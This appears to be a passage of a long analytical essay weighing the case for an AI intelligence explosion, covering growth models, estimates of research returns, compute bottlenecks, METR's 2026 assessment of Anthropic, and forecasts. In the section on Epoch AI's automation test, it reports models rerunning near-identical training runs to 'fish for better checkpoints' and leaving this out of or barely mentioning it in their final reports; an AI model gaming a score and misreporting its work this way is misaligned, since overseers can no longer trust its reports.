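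Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Engineers who had simulated one brain could quickly simplify the simulation or copy other brains. They could also give a machine a whole library to read or move it to better hardware. Thorstad accepts that all of this could happen but sees no reason to think it would go far enough. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence in one leap, which Thorstad says merely restates the hope behind the singularity hypothesis. That complaint is fair, because showing that something is possible doesn't show that it's likely.

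Bostrom appeals to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to argue that recalcitrance falls. He supposes that machines have doubled in capacity about every 18 months under roughly constant design effort. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant. The research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He sees the same pattern in medicine, where a billion dollars of research produced over forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

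This correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad thinks. Over those 43 years, a doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors about 3 million times. The effort per doubling rose eighteenfold, but the effort per additional transistor fell to about 1/160,000 of what it had been. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit, so hardware recalcitrance fell almost as fast as his hyperbolic model requires.

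His more serious objection is that growth in transistor counts isn't the same as growth in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. If so, exponential growth in intelligence would need even faster growth in computing power. He adds, "And hyperbolic growth? Don't ask." The findings are evidence against the premise, but the joke only repeats that the conclusion is hard to believe.

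But whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. A chess player with a 400-point Elo lead is expected to score ten times as many points in games as the weaker player. A program that gains 400 Elo points every few years is improving linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chalmers concedes that his own argument also depends on the scale, since any measure of intelligence on which it works can be converted, perhaps by taking logarithms, into one on which it fails. Thorstad asks advocates for a better measure. One answer is to measure how much sooner each improvement brings the next, instead of measuring intelligence.

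### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the octopus

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, thinks the idea of a machine that raises its own intelligence is confused. Yudkowsky quoted and answered Chollet's essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

Chollet argues that intelligence is always specialised. Octopuses and humans are each good at their own way of life, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He cites a theorem that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that we don't face all possible problems, and that the real world is full of patterns. If a coin has landed heads a thousand times, anyone sensible expects heads again, though someone who considered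 every sequence of heads and tails equally likely would still say 50–50. A mind that finds more kinds of pattern will do better in the real world, as humans have done compared with octopuses, for example by walking on the moon.

Chollet also argues that a brain can do little without the civilisation around it. He says that a clever child raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and that people with very high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky answers that the cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer that no primate could. He says the differences among humans are tiny compared with those among possible minds, and points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed what people had learned about the game over many centuries.

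These replies defeat the claim that an explosion is impossible, but they don't show that one is likely. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself and get a clear result after each one, whereas an AI researcher often has to run an expensive experiment to learn whether an idea works. Chalmers avoids the argument about general intelligence by arguing that an explosion needs only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others people care about.

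Chollet's best objection is that self-improvement is already common and hasn't led to an explosion. Better robots help make better robots, and scientists use the results of earlier science. Yet physicists didn't achieve more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, although there were many more of them. Chollet concludes that bottlenecks and diminishing returns keep progress from such loops roughly linear. This is a good reason to doubt the third premise.

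Yudkowsky says that the exponential growth of world economic output refutes Chollet's argument. But exponential growth can be slow, and 3 percent a year is not an explosion. He largely agrees with Chollet about the recent history of science, but blames its slow progress on human bureaucracies, which he doesn't expect to slow down a single machine. He offers no evidence for that explanation. His estimate of what faster researchers could achieve is more useful. If AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had to use today's computers, he would expect progress to speed up by perhaps 50 times, because they would still have to wait for experiments.

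Chollet opens by comparing the belief in an intelligence explosion with the science fiction film *Transcendence*. The comparison shows why the idea sounds silly but is not a reason to reject any premise of the argument. Yudkowsky makes the same point about taxi drivers who say "Oh, like Skynet!" when they hear that he works on AI.

### The simplest growth model

Economists who study innovation have an equation that covers both the advocates' feedback loop and the sceptics' diminishing returns. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let *L* be research effort. Then, apart from a constant,

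d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*b*) *L*^*a*

The number *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0, the same effort always raises *A* by the same percentage per year. The higher *b* is, the faster that percentage falls as *A* rises. The number *a* measures how much adding researchers helps. If *a* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If researchers duplicate one another's work, *a* is lower.

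While people do the research, *L* depends on how many of them a company can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *L* and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(*a*−*b*)

The ratio *r* = *a*/*b*, called the returns to research, is the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1.

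Suppose *b* is 1. If *a* is 1.2, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 87 percent as long as the one before. If *a* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the one before. Times in the table are multiples of the time the first doubling takes.

| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for ten doublings | 20.2 | 10 | 5.8 |
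| Speed of progress after ten doublings | a quarter | unchanged | 4 times |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | never completed | never completed | 7.7 |

The model produces an intelligence explosion at 1.2 but not at 0.8, though the difference takes a while to show. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, and even at 1.2 progress is then only four times as fast as at the start. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all ten take a little over two years at 1.2 and seven and a half years at 0.8.

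Bostrom's hyperbolic model is the same equation with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which means that ideas never get harder to find. Thorstad's objection that good ideas become harder to find is therefore decisive against that version, but not against the general model, which allows for this and can still produce an explosion. For Moore's law, effort doubled about four times while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, which gives an *r* of roughly 5. That figure doesn't carry over to AI software, because the effort includes spending on equipment and chips don't design their successors unaided. But it shows that research can get much harder and still have an *r* far above 1.

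The equation also assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same as *A* rises by many orders of magnitude. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted hyperbolic growth to world population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The model fitted the past well, but then people began to have fewer children.

### What researchers have estimated

If research effort and software have both grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of the effort. Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated *r* this way in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. Davidson and Houlden refined the analysis in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier studied computer chess programs, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill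 studied several areas of AI in 2025. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli compared these figures with a new one.

| Source | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | computer chess |
| Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 | several areas of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | computer vision |
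| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | language models |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | mainly the efficiency of running AI models |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The estimates are also less independent than they look, because Eth and Davidson and then Davidson and Houlden drew heavily on the same earlier study. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly concluded that the returns might be high enough for hyperbolic growth in software, but that the evidence then available wasn't conclusive. It also reports a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 percent chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach a human level.

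Chan and colleagues work out what Ho and Whitfill's figures would imply. Averaged over three areas, *a* is 1.40 and *b* is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

However, an *a* of 1.40 is suspicious. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by more than 2.6, but most economists assume that *a* can't exceed 1 because researchers get in one another's way. If we lower *a* to 1 and keep *r* the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about two years. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, and *a* and *b* together determine how quickly.

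Chan and colleagues also explain why the true *r* could be lower or higher than the estimates. Computing power grew enormously during the years studied, and some software improvements work well only at large scale. Researchers may therefore have credited software with gains that also needed more chips, which would make their estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low. The measures of effort are also rough. Ho and Whitfill, for example, count the people who publish papers in a field.

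Tadepalli's result shows how close the question is. The software's efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (0.92 in natural logarithms), while the staff of leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4 (0.86). Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an *r* of about 1.07. The 0.92 is an average of four estimates. The estimate that best matches what the model needs is 1.17, and using it alone would raise *r* to about 1.36.

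### Tasks that machines can't do

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research and that enough weak researchers can match a few strong ones. Tadepalli points out that, under the second assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Thorstad challenges the first assumption with an argument from bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be made faster and the rest can't, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast. This is a sound argument against an explosion in which people always do a fixed share of the work. It is weaker if that share keeps shrinking. When AI does 99 percent of the work, the limit is a hundredfold speedup, and at 99.9 percent it is a thousandfold.

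Tadepalli builds a model in which AI never does quite all of the research. For an explosion to happen in this model, AI systems have to take over the remaining tasks fast enough and also become more efficient fast enough at the tasks they already do. If they take over tasks too slowly, human work holds everything up. Efficiency matters because a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks, which leaves less for each one. For each requirement he calculates a version of *r* that must exceed 1. It is 3.45 for taking over tasks, with a 95 percent range from 0.60 to 8.22, and for efficiency it is the 1.07 in the table.

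He then drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges the evidence allows. Of these, 49 percent met both requirements. In 37 percent only efficiency fell short, and in 7 percent only the takeover of tasks did. He warns that 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how he chose the ranges. The result still suggests that the data don't settle the matter, and that hard-to-automate tasks may be a smaller obstacle than Thorstad supposes. Tadepalli found that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than learning everything else in the model would.

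### Running out of computing power

None of this includes the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Suppose a company has a million artificial researchers but only enough chips to test a hundred ideas a week. Adding more researchers might help if they choose better ideas or design smaller tests, or it might only lengthen the wait for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which of these is closer to the truth. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. For lorries and drivers σ is close to 0, because a firm with ten lorries gains nothing from an eleventh driver on the same shift. If σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

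In their model, if σ is above 1, an explosion happens when *r* is above 1, just as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps useful research effort. An explosion then requires *b* to be negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, even a constant staff of human researchers would eventually cause one, which the two economists consider fairly implausible.

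They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace staff with computing should respond by buying much more computing per employee. On this measure, they estimated σ at 2.58, so an explosion remained possible.

But as AI models grow, testing an idea properly may require larger experiments. So Whitfill and Wu also counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, and on this measure they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for lorries and drivers. Data from the same companies and years therefore produced one estimate that allows an explosion and another that practically rules it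 out.

Neither answer deserves much confidence, since there were only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for how much computing went into research. They assumed it was always a third of what a company used to train its models, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments hardly varies, so it is very hard to learn what companies do when that number changes. They acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

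Eth and Davidson reply to such worries that better algorithms have in the past made experiments and training runs more efficient, so researchers could keep running them faster. Whitfill and Wu answer that better algorithms also make the next large model more powerful, and the experiments have to keep up with it. Extrapolating from small experiments helps, but it removes the bottleneck only if AI systems keep getting better at extrapolating. Chan and colleagues say people can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, and they conclude that the evidence on computing power is mixed. The bottleneck is therefore a real reason to doubt the third premise, though nobody has shown how strong it is.

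### How fast and how far

Some steps in AI research take time however clever the researcher is. Training a leading model from scratch, for example, can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. He thinks this is very unlikely to be possible in practice.

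That is a good objection to a literal singularity, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require one. If we apply the rule behind Bostrom's hyperbolic growth once every three months, a system at level *A* raises the next one by *A*². Starting from 1, the levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after fifteen months, more than 3 million. They never become infinite, but they grow far faster than exponentially. Whether real systems could follow so steep a rule is the earlier question about *a* and *b*.

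Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, extends the objection about time. In his simulations, a more intelligent agent is better at choosing which hypothesis to test, but each test takes as long as it would for any other agent. An agent nine times as good at choosing is at most nine times as fast. When each test takes a hundred times as long, as it might in a laboratory rather than on a computer, even a perfect chooser needs about 95 times as long to finish. This is a strong reason to doubt that superintelligent machines would transform medicine or manufacturing within weeks. It is a weaker reason to doubt an explosion in AI research, where many tests are digital, and Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker for purely digital work.

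Thorstad's remaining reason is that every growth process eventually meets physical limits. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Much of this objection doesn't affect Eth and Davidson's argument, which concerns better software on existing hardware. Software must have limits too, and Chan and colleagues accept that *r* will eventually fall below 1. The size of an explosion depends on how much software can improve before then. If today's software is within a factor of ten of the best possible, an explosion would end almost as soon as it began, even with an *r* of 2.

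Davidson and Houlden try to allow for this. Their model includes the distance to the limits of software, the initial speed-up from automating AI research, and the diminishing returns from adding researchers who work in parallel. They guess that an explosion has about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period.

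## What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 says about imminence

Ordinary progress can be very fast. If a company keeps hiring people and buying chips, and its software doubles in efficiency every six months, the software will be 64 times as efficient after three years, even without an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires AI systems to do most of the AI research, and their work has to make the doubling time shrink.

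Evidence about AI can concern capability (what the systems can do), the speed of research, or feedback (whether faster research makes the next speed-up larger). There is plenty of evidence about capability. The best evidence about speed dates from November 2026 and is partly secret. There is still very little evidence about feedback.

### Longer tasks and famous theorems

METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can usually complete, is the best-known measure of capability. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days but was doubling about every 135 days in 2025. The older rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and the newer rate by about 6.5.

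Epoch AI looked for the same change in four measures of capability. It fitted several curves to each measure and checked how well they predicted data that hadn't been used to fit them. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because companies had introduced models that reason step by step. People invented those models, so the acceleration isn't evidence that AI had begun to improve itself.

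The horizon has since become hard to measure. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Understanding AI pointed out that nobody could then tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. The model did worse on an open-ended research task, where it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

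METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on the next model, Mythos 5.2, judging it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Measurement remains a problem, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

AI systems made their most famous advances of 2026 in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent covered special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly one in eleven, and each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. On 20 November an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis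 with internal Claude models.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most solved in any earlier year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade, which is evidence against some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples.

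This is very strong evidence of capability, and it means people can no longer doubt an explosion on the grounds that machines can't have important new ideas. But mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can easily check a formal proof, whereas testing ideas for training a model often requires expensive experiments. Nobody has yet shown that the theorems have made AI research faster. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he expected some once people had understood the new ideas.

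### How much faster research has become

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter Import AI that most people he met at leading AI companies now wrote code entirely through AI systems. Increasingly, they also had AI write the tests and check the code. This shows how much of the coding AI does, but research also involves choosing questions, running experiments and interpreting the results.

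Anthropic has reported a large rise in how much code its staff produce. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, argues that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing can speed up the other half, she could use at most twice as much code, even if writing it took no time. If her output of code rises much more than that, either the rest of her work has become faster too or much of the extra code is worth little, and we can't tell which from the amount of code alone.

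Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps, as Anthropic did for its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) judged the answers to be little evidence of the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when they had actually taken 19 percent longer. The tools are far better now, but that doesn't mean people have become better at estimating their effect.

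METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most important evidence so far about the speed of research. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

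These figures depend on the method used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. But it was sure that faster growth in training computing power hadn't caused the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

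Outsiders can't check the most important steps. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change in pace. Only the scores of unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

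Anthropic's public account was more modest than METR's, which makes it less likely that the company was exaggerating to look impressive before selling shares to the public. In August Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both organisations could still be misreading the same data.

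In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud independently tested whether newer models speed up research. They randomly assigned participants to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains AI models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a small pilot with a single task, and success was easy to measure because it depended only on how fast the program ran.

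### Ten times the labour?

If Anthropic's progress has doubled, its researchers must have become much more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

Capabilities improve because of better software and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

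Better software in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labour needed, so Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies the researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at twelve.

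The answer depends on the model. If software has to improve 2.5 times as fast, a model that weights labour and experiments equally requires about six times the labour, but if labour counts for two-thirds and experiments for one-third, four times is enough. Ten times the labour is also hard to reach because of Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. The work that AI can't speed up must take no more than a tenth of the researchers' old working time. The agreement with the staff's own estimate is weak support, because METR has explained why such estimates are unreliable.

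### Research that AI can't yet do alone

Several tests have examined whether AI systems can do a whole research project without help. In the most informative one, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of time on specialised chips and no internet access. Each had to invent a new way to improve a model after its main training. The testers used a human-made method for comparison, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Researchers had published that method too recently for either system to have seen it.

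Sol achieved 15 percent of that method's gain after the testers adjusted for how much its technique slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both systems repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. A researcher using these systems would have to check everything they reported, which would take up some of the time saved.

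Newer models did better but still didn't match the human result, even though they had probably seen the published method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of these models by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too but gave up after several discouraging experiments. Even with the full text of the paper, Fable 5 fell short of the original score. So the systems have trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out.

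The test is harder than it sounds because Epoch AI chose a human project that had succeeded. Many research teams with the same budget would also have failed to invent anything as good, and most such failures go unpublished. The 15 percent score, which is based on a single invention, therefore shows that AI fell well short of a good published result, but not how AI compares with an ordinary researcher.

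Other tests with different designs point the same way. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues from these cases that benchmarks mislead because they mostly contain narrow tasks with easily verified answers. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) tested agents on 25 machine learning problems, giving them twelve hours and leaving them to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target.

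Epoch AI also tried to automate its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks from its everyday work in October, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and the verdict was "not yet". Stronger models had been released by the time Hong (2026) tested six for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, but none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

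These findings about capability are good evidence that AI could not yet replace AI researchers in the autumn of 2026. They don't contradict METR's estimate of the speed of research, because an assistant that writes the code and runs the experiments can save a researcher a lot of time even if she still has to choose the question and reject bad results. Clark makes a similar distinction in Import AI. He is very confident that AI will keep improving at engineering, but says there is only thin evidence that it can supply the rare insights that change a field.

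### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

If Anthropic keeps making progress at a steady double the old pace, that will be impressive, but in an intelligence explosion the pace would keep rising.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the feedback loop into three steps. Better models do more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings show that the first step is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in the models brought a large increase in research labour.

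He has learned less about the second step. If a shortage of computing power for experiments made extra labour almost useless, AI could hardly have doubled the speed of progress, so he rejects the strongest version of that objection. But the shortage could still become serious at three or five times the old speed. He also sees some evidence that a given amount of research effort now produces more progress than he had expected. Overall, he has become much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

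That is a reasonable reading of data that mostly compare one period with another, though more measurements in between would help. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has tried combining an estimate that AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 with an estimate that it made progress 1.7 times as fast in November. If both are right, the extra progress due to AI more than tripled in six months, from 20 percent to 70 percent. Feedback would produce a rise like this, but a small error in either estimate would change the trend a lot. New chips and human ideas also improved models during those months, so not all of the rise would have come from AI improving AI.

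The supply of chips is growing more slowly than it did. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. This slowdown is a reason to expect ordinary progress to slow too, and it could leave automated researchers waiting for experiments to run. It also makes recent progress harder to explain by hardware alone. Meanwhile, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, mostly because newer chips suit that work better. Companies can therefore run many more automated researchers, even if they can't test all their ideas.

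METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too, so the finding should reassure advocates less than it would if other economists and engineers could examine the analysis.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the main alternative to forecasts of an explosion. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish new AI methods from the products that use them and from people's adoption of those products, and argue that each advances at its own pace. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too.

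The economic data fit this so far. Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3 percent. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". But these figures measure adoption, and are almost no evidence about research inside a few AI companies. If an explosion had begun there in October 2025, the productivity statistics for 2026 could easily look the same.

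The account counts against an explosion only if it applies to AI research itself. The newsletter that Narayanan and Kapoor founded has addressed this by reporting agents' failures on open-ended questions. Its argument is strongest when answers are hard to check, and it fits the year's results surprisingly well. AI did best in mathematics, where computers can verify proofs, and did badly when researchers had to judge whether a result was worth having. METR's index also consists of well-specified tasks, so a doubling on the index might correspond to less progress in less clearly specified work.

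However, much of AI research consists of well-specified tasks, such as making a program run faster, and automating those was apparently enough to speed up Anthropic's work. The two sides therefore disagree about how much automation can speed up research before the need for human judgement becomes the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be seriously weakened if agents began to produce open-ended research that its original investigators accepted. The case for an explosion would be seriously weakened if agents still couldn't do so after several more generations of models.

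### What forecasters expect

In surveys, AI researchers give much later dates than the people who follow METR's work most closely. In a 2023 survey cited in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, almost 3,000 researchers gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 AI could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The article says "every job", but when the survey asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116, even though an occupation is just a collection of tasks. Neither question asked about an intelligence explosion, and the survey predates models that reason step by step.

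Expectations had already changed by August 2025. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study, said that if trends continued, AI agents might in under a decade match human researchers on difficult projects that last months.

The AI Futures Project now expects something similar in about a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as an AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. In August even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, gave such an AI only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar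 work before 2028.

They reached their new dates partly by extending several trends:

| What they extended | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI systems' skill at choosing what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Gains in labour that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Gain in research speed for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
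| Their full model, if AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but they rest on much of the same evidence. Most of it comes from one company, and METR's report influenced the forecasters more than anything else. If METR has overestimated the speed-up, several of the dates are too early. The group's model also recently underestimated progress. Less than three months before METR's report, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. That error doesn't support the sceptics, but a model that was so wrong so recently isn't a precise guide to the next year.

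A superhuman AI researcher would meet the first requirement for an explosion, that AI does most of the research. The dates in the table don't settle whether progress would then keep accelerating, which would depend on the returns to research and the computing power available for experiments.

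## How to weigh the heuristic against the direct argument

The listener has now examined the argument and found no premise she can call false. But the evidence for some premises is thin, and she still finds the conclusion hard to believe. To settle on a probability, she has to decide how much weight to give the argument and how much to give her disbelief.

A paper about particle accelerators contains a useful formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how far to trust a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. They point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

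P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a hidden flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the report's argument is flawed.

Such flaws do occur. Before the Brookhaven accelerator started up, physicists calculated that the yearly risk of it turning the earth into "strange matter" was below 2 in a billion. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to a 0.3 percent chance of error overall, which is far higher than the risk they were estimating. The machine had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. The physicists had treated the earth's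 long survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived. The corrected estimate was even lower, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

Doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates in the same way. Suppose a listener thinks an intelligence explosion by 2030 is 90 percent likely if an argument for it is sound, with the other 10 percent covering wars, bans and Chalmers's other defeaters. If the argument fails, the listener still gives an explosion a 2 percent chance, because it might happen another way.

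| Chance that the argument is sound | Probability of an explosion |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 6 percent |
| 30 percent | 28 percent |
| 60 percent | 55 percent |

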